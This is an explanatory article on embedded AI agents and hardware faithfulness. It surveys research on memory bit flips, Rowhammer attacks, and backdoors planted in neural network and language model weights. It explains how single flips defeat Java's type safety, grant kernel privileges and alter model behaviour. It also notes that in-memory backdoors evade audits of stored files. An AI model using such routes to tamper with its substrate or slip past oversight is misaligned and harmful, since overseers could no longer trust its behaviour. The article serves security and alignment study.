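# Embedded agents that can physically alter the hardware running them

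## What it means for hardware to execute code faithfully

A computer program is a list of instructions that a physical machine carries out. The machine executes the program faithfully if it does exactly what its instruction set specifies and nothing else that matters. People who write programs or prove theorems about them nearly always assume faithful execution, and the assumption holds so reliably in daily use that most programmers seldom have reason to think about it.

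The hardware that stores and runs a program is its substrate. It consists of silicon, metal and electric charge, and running any program changes the currents and temperatures inside it. These changes hardly ever matter for a spreadsheet, but they could matter more for an agent, a program that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. An agent's own computer is part of the world the agent acts on. If its actions can alter that computer, they can undermine an assumption behind proofs about how the agent will behave, namely that the hardware executes the agent's code faithfully.

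### From transistors to agents

Engineers build computers in layers. Each layer has a specification, and people working on the layer above rely on that specification and ignore what lies beneath it.

At the lowest level, hardware consists of transistors, tiny electrical switches that handle voltage, which varies continuously. *The Digital Abstraction* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2017), the text of an undergraduate lecture, uses a thought experiment to show why computing directly with a continuous quantity goes wrong. The brightness of each point in a picture is encoded as a voltage between 0 and 1 volt, and the voltages pass through a chain of blocks, some of which copy their input while others invert it. With an even number of inverters, the picture should come out unchanged, but it comes out blurred because every block introduces a small error and the errors add up. A slightly corrupted voltage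 can't be distinguished from a correct voltage for a slightly different picture.

The remedy is to recognise only two values. A voltage at or below some threshold counts as 0, and a voltage at or above a higher threshold counts as 1. In the "forbidden zone" between them, a circuit may behave in any way. Each component can then clean up small errors before they accumulate. A component must have digital inputs, digital outputs, a table that gives the output for every combination of inputs, and an upper limit on the time the output takes to settle. In the lecture, these four conditions are called the static discipline. A circuit built from such components without loops meets the same conditions, so designers can make it as large as they like without analysing the physics again.

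The static discipline applies only while voltages and timing stay within their limits. Electrical noise pushes voltages toward the forbidden zone. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, much of this noise comes from the circuit's normal operation, for instance when one wire disturbs its neighbour. Designers predict how large the noise will be and leave a margin for it. Because the circuit's activity depends on the program, setting the margin partly involves predicting what programs will do.

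The instruction set is the layer above the circuits. It lists the operations that a processor offers to software and defines the effect of each one on the processor's registers and on memory. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the manual for RISC-V, a free and open instruction set, describes RISC-V as the software-visible interface to many different possible chips. Its designers left out implementation details as far as they could. They also made it a rule that reads and writes of input and output devices "may have visible side effects, but accesses to main memory cannot".

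Most programs do not deal with the hardware directly. An operating system shares the processor among many programs and usually gives each its own address space, so one program cannot even refer to another's memory. A hypervisor, one level down, does much the same for whole operating systems. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and is supposed to preserve the program's behavior. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a machine-checked proof that it does this. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) finds that errors could still get in through the mathematical models of the source and target languages and through the way the compiler calls outside algorithms.

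The agent is the top layer. Its policy (the rule it uses to pick actions), its record of past observations and any explicit statement of its goals are stored as bits. Its designers rely on the layers below to preserve those bits and carry out the computation the policy prescribes.

Bugs often arise where the layers of a computer system meet. In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) observe that this happens when the developers of adjacent layers work from subtly different assumptions. To address this, they represented an application, its device drivers, a compiler and a RISC-V processor as one mathematical object and proved the whole thing correct. Their method cannot verify that the silicon matches the processor's design, because a proof can contain only a model of the silicon.

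### Comparing a machine with a calculation

To call a machine faithful is to compare a physical object with an abstract one, and it takes some care to state what the comparison is. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, proposed a framework for doing so, and Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, restate it with a simple example. Take a switch, and let "up" stand for 0 and "down" for 1. This mapping from physical states to abstract ones is the representation, R. (The opposite mapping would do equally well.) Now start the machine in a physical state p. Physics carries p to a later state H(p). On the abstract side, the computation C carries R(p) to C(R(p)). The machine and the mathematics agree if

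d( C(R(p)), R(H(p)) ) ≤ ε

where d measures the distance between two abstract states and ε is a tolerance that depends on the problem. For the binary sum 01 + 10 the abstract answer is 11, and the machine has done its job if its final physical state, read through R, also comes out as 11. When the two sides disagree, a scientist who is modelling nature corrects the model. A computer engineer corrects the machine.

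In ordinary use, nobody works through the abstract computation themselves, since computers are meant to save people that work. A fault, meaning a departure of the hardware's state or result from its specification, can therefore go unnoticed unless something else reveals it.

The formula also compares only what R picks out. A chip that adds correctly satisfies the condition even if it heats up and the heat affects a neighboring chip or reveals information to someone with a thermometer.

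### Guarantees and their premises

A guarantee about a program is a theorem that the program will behave in a certain way if certain premises hold. If a premise is false for a particular machine, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to that machine.

*Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (Govindavajhala and Appel, 2003) concerns Java, a language that protects trusted programs from untrusted ones by checking in advance what type of data each operation will handle. Mathematicians had proved this type system sound, but Govindavajhala and Appel noted that all such proofs rest on the axiom that "the computer faithfully executes its specified instruction set". They then broke the protection with a Java program that exploited memory errors.

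More recent work used proof to reduce what must be assumed about the hardware. In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019) designed a simple processor, Silver, and proved results that run from a program's specification to a description of the processor's circuits. For one example, a program that counts words, the theorem assumes that the input is no longer than about 5 megabytes, that the right code and data are in memory at the start, and that memory and other external devices behave as modelled. Under those assumptions, the circuit will eventually halt, and its output will be the correct count, or an initial part of it if the program ran out of memory. The researchers' list of what they had to take on trust includes the correct working of the memory module and of the FPGA (a chip whose circuitry engineers can configure after manufacture) on which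 Silver ran.

The team ran into a second difficulty when they tried to prove, for Silver, the long list of premises in an earlier theorem about their compiler. Some of the premises contradicted one another. The fault was in a condition on how pointers are aligned in memory and was easy to fix, but nobody had noticed it in the compiler's main theorem. Because the premises could not all be true, the theorem guaranteed nothing about any real machine until the condition was fixed. Proof checkers verify that a conclusion follows from its premises, but people have to judge whether those premises describe the world.

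### Integrity, correct computation and closed channels

The axiom of faithful execution packs together three claims, and hardware can violate any one of them while it respects the others.

Integrity means that stored values change only when an instruction writes to them. The RISC-V rule about side effects is a version of this, since it forbids an access to one location in main memory from altering another. DRAM, the usual type of memory chip, stores each bit as charge on a capacitor, and that charge can be disturbed. A cosmic ray can cause a bit flip, such as turning a stored 0 into a 1. The program then reads back a different word from the one it wrote, even though every instruction worked as specified.

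Correct computation means that each instruction gives its specified result. Lööw and colleagues proved that, for any number of instructions the specification executes, the Silver processor's memory and registers will match the specification's after some number of clock cycles. Their model assumes that signals settle by the end of each cycle. If the clock runs too fast for real gates to finish switching, the processor may store a half-finished value even if its memory is intact.

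Closed channels is the claim that nothing leaves the machine except its specified outputs. It is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a machine can execute every instruction correctly and still leak information. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, by Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, gives the example of the ARM Cortex-M3 processor, on which the time a multiplication takes depends on the numbers being multiplied. The product is always correct, but if one of the numbers is secret, anyone who can measure the delay may learn something about it.

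The same researchers built Parfait, a framework for proving that certain small devices that hold cryptographic keys do not leak information. The proof must show that an emulator with access to the device's specification, but not to the device, can reproduce everything an attacker would see on the device's digital wires, clock cycle by clock cycle. If it can, the signals on the wires and their timing reveal nothing beyond what the specification allows. The team proved this for a device with 2,300 lines of code and 13,500 lines of circuit description, using a 40-line specification. The threat model excludes radio emissions, temperature and power use, so the device could still leak information through these analogue channels.

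Different guarantees depend on different parts of the axiom. Type safety in Java requires integrity and correct computation, but not confidentiality. A proof that a device keeps a secret requires all three, as does any argument that an agent can affect the outside world only through outputs that its overseers watch.

### Alexei and Emmy

The axiom rests on a picture of the agent as separate from the world it deals with. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this picture with Alexei, a character playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, and nothing in the game can touch his brain, so he can treat himself as an unchanging atom. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic, and they include AIXI, a well-known mathematical model of an ideal learner. Their other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent,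 who lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that environment, is made of the same kind of parts, can reason about and change herself, and has no well-defined input and output channels. Every program running on a real computer is physically embedded, as Emmy is, but assuming faithful execution lets people reason about the program as if it were dualistic.

### Routes from an agent to its own hardware

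An agent's output can reach its substrate in several ways.

- Memory accesses are available to every program. According to Govindavajhala and Appel, DRAM is most prone to error while data is moving in or out of its cells. In the effect known as Rowhammer, repeated access to some rows of memory flips bits in rows nearby.
- Many processors let software adjust their voltage and clock speed, usually to save energy. The limits within which circuits work correctly depend on both settings.
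- Any computation draws current, gives off heat and radiates, in patterns that vary with the work being done. Nearby circuits can pick up these emissions as noise, and an observer can pick them up as information. Govindavajhala and Appel also raised the possibility that a program could heat memory chips just by keeping them busy, though they did not test it.
- Some programs control physical actuators. Control engineers distinguish the controller from the "plant" that it regulates, and Horsman and colleagues analyse a digital thermostat in those terms. The distinction blurs when the plant includes the controller, as with a program that manages the cooling of the building where its own server stands.
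- Software can produce hardware designs. A program generated the circuit description of Silver from functions written in formal logic, and an ordinary processor on the same board loaded the finished design onto the FPGA. An agent that does such work helps to settle what later programs, possibly including its own successors, will run on.

These routes require very different levels of permission. Every program must use memory to run, but voltage settings are normally reserved for the operating system, and an agent has actuators or a chip-design job only if someone has provided them.

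### Whether an effect exists, could be used, or would be

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate three questions: whether a given physical effect exists on a given piece of hardware, whether an agent could find and use it, and whether the agent would do so.

Researchers can determine whether a physical effect exists by experimenting on chips, and they have done so thoroughly for some of the routes above. Whether an agent could use the effect depends on what it knows, what access it has, and whether it can observe the results of its attempts. In most of the security literature, human researchers found the attacks, often with laboratory equipment and many tries, so a published attack is only indirect evidence of what a program could discover unaided. Whether an agent would use the effect depends on its goals, or on what its training rewarded. Each question needs its own evidence, because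 a memory chip can be vulnerable whether or not the agent using it is able or inclined to tamper with it.

The form of the guarantee determines how many of the questions need an answer. The soundness theorem for Java covers every program that passes the type check, so one program that can cause memory errors is enough to defeat it, whatever that program's purpose. The theorem about counting words concerns one fixed program, and it can fail only if that program, or something else on the machine, causes a fault. A learning agent falls between these cases, since its code may be fixed while its behaviour depends on what it has learned. In their conclusion, Govindavajhala and Appel made the related point that engineers had designed protection against memory errors with natural accidents in mind, and that many of the assumptions behind that protection change once an attacker can choose which program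 runs.

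## What a few wrong bits do to programs and neural networks

In 2003, Govindavajhala and Appel broke Java's protection with a program that follows all the rules of the language. It passes the type check, which Java runs only once, before the program starts. It then needs a single bit flip, from any cause, to escape all of Java's restrictions.

### One pointer with two types

A Java program keeps its data in objects. A pointer is a number that gives the address where an object begins, and its type specifies how to read the data there, including which slots contain ordinary numbers and which contain more pointers. According to the soundness theorem, a type-checked program can never use an ordinary number as a pointer. Java's security depends on this, because a program that could do so could make up any address and overwrite the data there, including the record of its own permissions.

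The attack program creates one object of type A and fills as much memory as it can with objects of type B. Almost every slot in these objects contains the address of the single A object. The program then rereads the slots repeatedly until one changes.

If a flip alters one bit of a pointer, the pointer leads to the wrong place, but memory is so uniform that the slots around that place almost certainly contain the address of the A object as well. When the program follows the damaged pointer, it reads a slot that should contain a pointer to a B under the type rules but instead contains a pointer to the A. The program now has two pointers to the same object, one of each type, and one slot in that object counts as a number under one type and as a pointer under the other. By writing a number through one pointer and using it as an address through the other, the program can reach any part of the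 Java system's memory.

Govindavajhala and Appel worked out what share of all possible flips would be good enough. On the version of Java made by IBM, the program ran in 467 megabytes of memory and created 422,066 objects with 249 usable pointers each. Of the 32 bits in a pointer, 26 would do. A flip in one of the highest bits sends the pointer outside the program's memory, and a flip in either of the two lowest gives an address that falls in the middle of a word. The share is therefore

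(422,066 × 249 × 26) / (8 × 467 × 2^20) ≈ 0.70

where the denominator is the number of bits in 467 megabytes. For comparison, they cite an earlier study of ssh, a common program for logging in to remote computers, in which an error in the program's instructions compromised security with a probability of about 0.1%. Nobody had arranged the memory of ssh to make errors useful.

They then tested the prediction with flips at random places throughout a computer's physical memory. The machine had 128 megabytes, of which the Java program filled less than half, so the predicted success rate was lower, at 0.32. In 3,032 trials, the program took over the Java system 998 times, a rate of 0.33. In another 355 trials, it detected a flip but crashed when it tried to use the damaged pointer. Most of the remaining flips had no noticeable effect. On Sun's version of Java, the program succeeded in 112 of 292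 trials, or 0.38 against a prediction of 0.34. A separate program with full privileges caused all these flips, so the trials did not measure how hard it is to get one.

The researchers opened a desktop computer and warmed its memory chips with a lamp. Errors began to appear at roughly 80 to 100 °C. An attempt succeeds if a usable flip arrives before one that crashes the machine, and the researchers estimated from the earlier trials that this would happen about 71% of the time. Some 15 attempts with the lamp roughly matched that estimate. The method was crude, and when too many bits flipped at once, the errors sometimes spread to the disk and ruined the operating system. An attacker who couldn't open the case would have to heat the whole machine, and other parts might fail before the memory did.

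The main defence that Govindavajhala and Appel proposed was ECC, which stores extra bits so that memory can detect or repair a small number of flips. They said the protection has to cover the whole path between memory and processor, because the attack works wherever the error occurs, and that the system has to log errors and shut down untrusted programs when it detects a burst of them. Even then, three or more flips in the same word could get past the usual codes.

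### Intended machines and weird states

The Java attack depends on a program written for the purpose. Asking whether an ordinary program would survive a bit flip requires a definition of what it means for a program to go wrong. Dullien (2017) proposed one in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*.

Dullien starts from the machine the programmer had in mind. It is a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules that give the next state and output for each state and input. Any program on a computer with finite memory corresponds to such a machine, although hardly anyone writes it down. The program is an emulator that makes a general-purpose computer behave like the intended machine.

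Seen this way, the computer's possible states fall into three groups. Some represent a state of the intended machine. Others are transitory, meaning the computer is on its way from one intended state to the next and will get there whatever input arrives. The rest are weird states, which correspond to nothing in the intended machine. A programming mistake, a hardware fault or an error in copying the program can put the computer into a weird state, and the definition doesn't depend on the cause.

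A computer in a weird state usually keeps running. It applies its normal operations to data they were never meant for, and each new input triggers another operation. Anyone who can send inputs is in effect programming a computer that nobody designed, which Dullien calls a weird machine. An exploit is a program for the weird machine, a series of inputs that makes it violate a security property of the intended machine.

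This requires a precise security property. Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs, each made up of a password and a secret. Both are nonzero 32-bit numbers. When someone sends a stored password, the server returns the matching secret and then deletes the pair.

Security takes the form of a game. An attacker prepares a strategy for talking to the server, possibly a randomised one, and a defender picks a password and a secret at random. The attacker exchanges n₁ messages with the server, the defender stores the pair, and the attacker exchanges another n₂ messages. The server is secure if, for every strategy,

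P[the server outputs the defender's secret] ≤ (n₁ + n₂) / 2^32

The right-hand side is the chance of succeeding by guessing passwords blindly. For the version of the server that Dullien goes on to defend, the proof assumes that this bound holds as long as nothing corrupts the memory.

### Two versions of one password server

Dullien then lets the attacker freeze the server once, at any moment after the defender has stored the pair, flip one bit of its memory and let it continue. This attack affects two versions of the server very differently, although both correctly implement the same intended machine.

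One version keeps its pairs in a linked list. Each entry takes up three memory cells, which contain a password, a secret and the address of the next entry. If the attacker flips the lowest bit of one of these addresses, the server starts reading an entry one cell too late. It reads the entry's secret as a password and the address after it as a secret. The attacker supplied that entry, so the attacker knows the supposed password and can send it to the server, which accepts it. The server then deletes the false entry, which overwrites the defender's password in the next cell with an address the attacker can predict. The attacker sends that address as a password and receives the defender's secret, having sent only two messages since the flip.

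The other version stores its pairs in a plain array and searches it from start to finish. This is slower, but apart from the working registers the array contains only passwords and secrets. It has no addresses, so a flip can't redirect the server to the wrong cell. Dullien lists five possible effects of a flip, such as changing a password, changing a secret, or giving two entries the same password. For each one, the proof shows how an attacker who can't flip bits could get the same outputs with at most 10,000 extra messages, most of which fill up slots and empty them again. If the flip changes the defender's password, the attacker knows no more about the new password than about the old one. A flip therefore helps the attacker no more than 10,000 extra guesses would, out of about 4.3 billion possible passwords.

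The attacker in this proof chooses both the bit to flip and the moment, which is more control than real faults usually offer. But it gets only one flip, and it can't alter the first seven memory cells, which stand for the processor's registers, or the program's instructions, which Dullien's simplified computer keeps apart from the data. The proof doesn't cover two flips. It also relies on two lemmas, the list of five effects and a description of the transitory states, which Dullien states without proof, adding that they are easy to verify by inspecting the code.

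In both versions, the server makes only the jumps its program allows. Many defences against memory corruption check for disallowed jumps, so they would have missed the successful attack on the linked list.

### Policies stored as numbers

Many current AI agents store their policy in the weights of a neural network, which are numbers set during training. Dullien's definitions are hard to apply to these agents because nobody specified, state by state, what the network should do, and nearly any pattern of bits in the weights still gives a network that turns inputs into outputs. A bit flip may therefore replace the trained policy with a different one without producing an error that a checker could recognise.

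How much a flip changes a weight depends on how the computer writes the number down. A common format uses 32 bits, divided into a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, and the value is

v = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + mantissa)

A weight of 0.75 can become −0.75, 0.875, 1.5 or about 2.5 × 10^38, depending on which bit flips. To save memory, engineers often quantize a network, which means storing its weights as small integers, typically 8 bits long. A flip can then change a weight by at most half of a fixed range. Many researchers therefore regarded quantization as protection against random flips.

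### Backdoors from flipped weights

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, gave an image classifier a backdoor by flipping one bit. A network with a backdoor works normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Their method, OneFlip, selects a weight in the network's last layer that one flip will enlarge, then computes a faint pattern that strongly activates this weight when added to an image. Across four sets of images, the altered networks put 99.6% of the images with a trigger into the chosen class, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by an average of 0.06%.

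Li and colleagues used full access to the weights to choose which bit to flip. They flipped it on real machines with Rowhammer, by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. They also checked that the flip and the trigger were both necessary. With either one alone, the success rate stayed below 15%.

A year later, a competing team found OneFlip much less reliable on other memory chips. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on memory modules from three manufacturers. On a small classifier, it worked well with one module, but with another its success rate fell to 66.7% and the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images fell to 64.2%. This happened because Rowhammer also flips unintended bits, and the number of these varied greatly between modules. The share of memory pages (4-kilobyte blocks) with at least one vulnerable cell ranged from 7.1% to 60.9%.

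Roy and colleagues' own method starts from a map of the cells that flip on a particular module and designs the attack to include all the resulting flips. Like OneFlip, it requires full access to the weights, but it used many more flips, from 70 to 434 in the networks with 8-bit weights. It succeeded about 90% of the time on all three modules. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from between 90% and 94% but stayed above 83%.

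Some of that success came from the trigger alone. When the researchers kept the network away from vulnerable memory on one module, so that no weights changed, the trigger still worked on 62% of images with 8-bit weights and 49% with 32-bit weights. The flips therefore added 33 to 41 percentage points on that module. The method also worked on a larger classifier, but Roy and colleagues left transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to future work.

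Such a backdoor exists only in working memory. The copy on disk stays intact, and reloading the network from it removes the backdoor. An auditor who inspects the stored file, or loads a fresh copy to test, will therefore examine a clean network while the altered one keeps serving users.

### Flips in the code around the weights

A network also needs program code to carry out its arithmetic. Some companies compile a network into a standalone program, which turns its structure into machine instructions. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the effects of bit flips in those instructions instead of in the weights.

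A bit in an image classifier counted as vulnerable if flipping it alone reduced the classifier to guessing without crashing it. For networks that generate images, a bit counted if flipping it drastically changed the output. The 16 compiled networks tested had an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits each, about 2% of the bits in their code. These bits were spread throughout the program. One flip altered a comparison that determines whether each parallel thread has work to do, so every thread skipped its share of the calculation. Another made all the threads write their results to the same place.

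These researchers chose the bits with a search program that had access to the network's structure but not its weights. The program searched for bits that were vulnerable in several networks with the same structure, each trained on a different set of random noise. About 70% of the bits it picked were also vulnerable in the target, compared with about 2% of bits picked at random. On real memory chips, the team attacked nine of the compiled networks five times each. One flip was enough in 71.1% of these attacks, and 95.6% succeeded within three flips.

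Quantization gave hardly any protection here. The compiled networks with 8-bit weights needed an average of 1.4 to 1.6 flips, about the same as the others. The small range of an 8-bit weight limits how much a flip can change that weight, but it doesn't limit the damage from a flip in an instruction that handles thousands of weights.

### Language models

Language models have far more weights than these classifiers, so a single wrong bit should have little effect, and for most bits this seems to be true. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, a 2026 study, injected faults into the instructions that a graphics processor executes while running a model. Flips in the lowest bits of a number were almost harmless. Flips in the middle bits mostly caused errors that the system could detect, and the highest two bits were the most sensitive.

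The exceptions can be severe. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, searched for the worst single bit in seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with between 1.7 and 14 billion weights. They had full access to the weights and considered only flips that kept the altered weight within the range of the others in its layer, so that a simple check for extreme values would not detect it. With 16-bit weights, one flip pushed every model below chance on both tests, one of general knowledge and one of sentiment. When they flipped bits only in 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases, and the others took between three and seven.

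In most cases accuracy fell to zero. Guessing scores about 25% on a test with four options, so a score of zero suggests the models had stopped giving answers in the expected form. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, which stores about 128 billion bits at this precision, the search found 52 bits that could each push the general-knowledge score below chance.

Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, explain why a quantized network can be robust to random bit flips and still be fragile. To preserve accuracy, engineers quantizing a network keep a few small groups of numbers at high precision, such as the biases that image classifiers add to their intermediate results and the values that language models use to rescale theirs. In six image classifiers, a flip in a typical high-precision group disturbed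 the output 65 to 12,000 times as much, measured by expected squared change, as a flip in a typical group of 8-bit weights. But the 8-bit weights made up 90.3% to 99.8% of the bits, so a random flip nearly always hit one of them and had little effect.

An attacker using CoarseHammer needs to know the network's architecture but none of its weights, and can flip any bit in the sensitive groups. This makes a suitable memory cell much easier to find. For a memory module with very few vulnerable cells, the calculated probability of being able to flip one particular bit was 0.0026. The probability of being able to flip at least one bit in the image classifiers' sensitive groups was at least 0.948. On a real machine with a built-in defence against Rowhammer, a separate process without special privileges attacked four language models that had scored between 56.5% and 63.3% on a general-knowledge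 test. The median attack reduced each model's score to chance.

Defences designed for other attacks did not stop this one. In the image classifiers, limiting the range of intermediate values did not change the success rate, and a smaller network that checked the main one flagged more than 96% of inputs after the attack but couldn't recover the right answers. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) proposes protecting language models by transforming their weights without retraining. Its evaluation covers the 8-bit weights of the linear layers, so it leaves out the high-precision values that CoarseHammer relies on.

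### Breaking a model or redirecting it

A bit flip that changed what an agent did but left it competent would be more troubling for guarantees about behaviour than one that reduced it to guessing, because it would be harder to notice. OneFlip and ROBBIN achieved something like this in image classifiers, though only for inputs that contain a trigger.

The evidence for language models is thinner. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) used several existing search methods to choose which bits to flip, and found that the effect depended on the method. One flip could make a model tend to repeat the same string of text whatever the input, which changes its behaviour but hardly gives it a new goal.

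In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched the weights of Qwen and DeepSeek models for bits that would produce harmful answers when flipped. They report that flipping these bits produced such answers in 91.2% of samples, including a statement that humans should be exterminated. But the same flips reduced mean accuracy to 0.052, compared with 0.573 after flips in randomly chosen bits. This is weak evidence that one flip can give a working model different values, because the flips largely wrecked the models and a panel of AI agents judged the answers.

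*Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) comes closest to the subject of agents. It claims to be the first study of targeted bit flips in agents built on language models, and it identifies two points of attack that arise because such agents work in several stages. In its experiments, the new attack method consistently outperformed earlier ones. The study considers an outside attacker who selects which bits to flip in order to attack the agent.

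No model alters its own weights in these studies. People chose the bits, or wrote search programs that did, and in the Rowhammer experiments a separate process caused the flips. Damaging a network also appears to be much easier than controlling it. Chen and colleagues and Abumandour and colleagues didn't need to know the weights, but they mainly reduced networks to guessing. The researchers who planted backdoors could read every weight, and Roy and colleagues also needed a map of the memory chip. An agent that flipped bits in its own weights without such knowledge would most likely change nothing important or stop working properly.

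## Rowhammer and memory disturbed by nearby accesses

Govindavajhala and Appel used a lamp to cause errors in memory chips. Rowhammer causes them with software alone. A program that reads some parts of memory often enough can change the contents of nearby memory, even memory that belongs to another program or to the operating system. The program needs no special permission. Rowhammer clearly violates integrity, because none of the program's instructions writes to the locations that change.

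### How reading one row disturbs another

Each DRAM cell stores its bit as charge on a capacitor, which leaks until the bit is lost. The memory controller, a circuit that manages traffic between the processor and memory, therefore refreshes every cell at regular intervals by having the chip read it and restore its full charge. In main memory this interval has traditionally been 64 milliseconds, though some newer types of memory use 32 milliseconds or less. If a cell loses so much charge before it is refreshed that it reads as the opposite value, the refresh restores the wrong value at full strength.

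Memory cells form a grid. In the graphics memory that Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) studied in *GPUHammer*, a row holds 1 to 2 kilobytes and a bank has tens of thousands of rows. To read even one byte, the chip has to activate the entire row, connecting all the row's capacitors to wires and copying their contents into a buffer. It must close that row before opening another in the same bank.

Activating a row switches the voltage on a wire that runs its length. *HammerSim* (2026), which presents a simulator of the effect, explains that the resulting interference makes the capacitors in neighbouring rows lose charge faster. One activation makes no practical difference, but the losses add up until the neighbouring row is refreshed. If enough activations happen before then, the weakest cells in that row flip. The smallest number of activations that flips a bit is the Rowhammer threshold.

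Whether software can reach the threshold depends on timing. The controller typically has to wait about 45 nanoseconds between two activations in the same bank, so the number that fit between two refreshes is at most

64 ms / 45 ns ≈ 1.4 million

A memory chip with a higher threshold than this would be immune. The thresholds that Lin and colleagues collected from earlier work are much lower, and they have fallen as manufacturers packed smaller capacitors closer together. The threshold was 139,000 for DDR3, an older generation of main memory, and 10,000 for its successor, DDR4. LPDDR4, a low-power type used in phones and light laptops, had a threshold of 4,800.

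Refreshing rows more often allows fewer activations between refreshes, but ruling out flips this way alone would leave the controller no time for reading and writing. At 45 nanoseconds each, 4,800 activations take only about 0.2 milliseconds, so the controller would have to refresh every row about 300 times as often as it does with a 64-millisecond interval.

Programs rarely come near the threshold by accident. Processors keep recently used data in small, fast memories called caches, so most repeated reads never reach the DRAM. Small manufacturing variations also make some cells much easier to disturb than others, which is why Roy and colleagues found such large differences between memory modules when they tested backdoor attacks. The data stored in a row and its neighbours also affects whether cells flip.

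### From a reliability problem to control of a computer

Kim, Daly and colleagues published the first systematic study of rowhammer, *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, in 2014. They tested 129 DDR3 modules from three manufacturers and caused bit flips in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. Most of their tests used a rig that controls memory chips directly, but they also caused flips on ordinary Intel and AMD computers by running a short program with no special privileges. They described the effect mainly as a reliability problem but warned that an attacker might be able to exploit it.

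Seaborn and Dullien did so a year later at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws. *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges* (2015) describes two working attacks. One escaped from a sandbox that the Chrome browser used to run untrusted machine code. The other started as an ordinary Linux program and gained the privileges of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can read and change everything in memory.

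The attack on the kernel targeted page tables, where the operating system records what physical memory each program may use. The processor checks these tables whenever a program accesses memory. A program isn't allowed to write to its own page tables, but they are stored in DRAM, so a bit flip can change an address in one of them. The program may then gain access to memory that contains a page table, which lets it write its own permissions. The Java attack had the same structure.

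Later researchers achieved similar results on phones, from inside web browsers and over a network, as Lin, Qu and colleagues recount in *GPUThor* (2026). The browser results matter for the idea of a dualistic agent because a script in a web page achieved them with about as narrow an interface to its computer as any program has. Such a script cannot even specify a physical memory address.

### Defences inside the memory chip

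Manufacturers responded by building a defence into the memory. From DDR4 onwards, most chips have had some form of target row refresh (TRR), which is designed to detect rows that are activated unusually often and refresh their neighbours early. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes a common version that has a limited number of counters and so can track only a few rows. The details differ between manufacturers, who keep them secret.

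TRR can be very effective against attacks its designers anticipated. *PuDHammer* (2025) found that TRR reduced Rowhammer flips by 99.89% on average in one DDR4 module from SK Hynix. It reduced flips by just 15.62% when the experiments activated several rows at once, a proposed way of computing inside memory chips that also disturbs nearby cells. Ordinary software can't issue such operations on today's computers, but a chip that supported them would need a different defence.

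Research between 2020 and 2022 showed that TRR left many DDR4 modules vulnerable. *TRRespass* (Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues, 2020) produced bit flips in 13 of 42 modules that had been expected to withstand Rowhammer, by hammering more rows than the defence could track. *Blacksmith* (Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues, 2022) produced flips in all 40 DDR4 modules it tested, exploiting the fact that many trackers sample activations only at certain moments. It caused up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte.

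The third, *Half-Double* (Kogler, Juffinger and colleagues, 2022), showed that bits can be flipped two rows away from a busy row. Defences that refresh only the busy row's immediate neighbours assume this cannot happen. On recent Chromebooks whose memory had both TRR and error correction, the complete attack took less than 45 minutes on average. Protecting more rows helps, but it requires more refreshes. Refreshing a row also activates it, so the defence itself slightly disturbs the rows beyond.

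TRR is still useful, since each attack required a good deal of knowledge about undocumented hardware. But these results show that passing every known Rowhammer test does not guarantee a chip's integrity. The 29 modules that withstood TRRespass might fail against a better attack.

### DDR5

DDR5, the current generation of main memory, resisted Rowhammer attacks for longer. It has error correction inside each chip, more sophisticated TRR, and support for refresh management. Jattke, Marazzi and colleagues report in *McSee* that the DDR5 standard requires the memory controller to send special commands when a bank receives too many activations, which gives the chip extra time to refresh rows at risk.

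*ZenHammer* (Jattke, Wipfli and colleagues, 2024) reported the first bit flips on DDR5, but only in one of the ten modules tested. In its reply, AMD listed processors that support refresh management among the available protections. *ρHammer* (2025) revived attacks on DDR4 in newer Intel computers but did not succeed on DDR5, which it attributed to DDR5's more intricate defences.

That changed in September 2025, when researchers at ETH Zurich and Google first released an attack on DDR5. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) notes that DDR5 had been resisting Rowhammer in practice without refresh management commands, which suggested that better TRR in the chips was protecting it. The researchers worked out how this TRR operates and found that it had blind spots, though far fewer than the DDR4 versions and spread over many refresh intervals. They flipped bits in all 15 DDR5 modules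 they tested. On a production computer with default settings, they obtained root, the account with full control of a Linux system, in as little as 109 seconds.

*Phoenix*, an article by the security company Kaspersky, reports that the team also used the attack to read and write data in memory and to steal a private encryption key. All 15 modules came from SK Hynix, so the result doesn't show that every DDR5 module is vulnerable. The researchers told SecurityWeek that they tested only one manufacturer's modules because reverse engineering each defence takes so much work, and that nobody should assume other manufacturers' DDR5 is safe. The official vulnerability record, as published by GCVE (2025), covers SK Hynix DDR5 modules made from January 2021 to December 2024.

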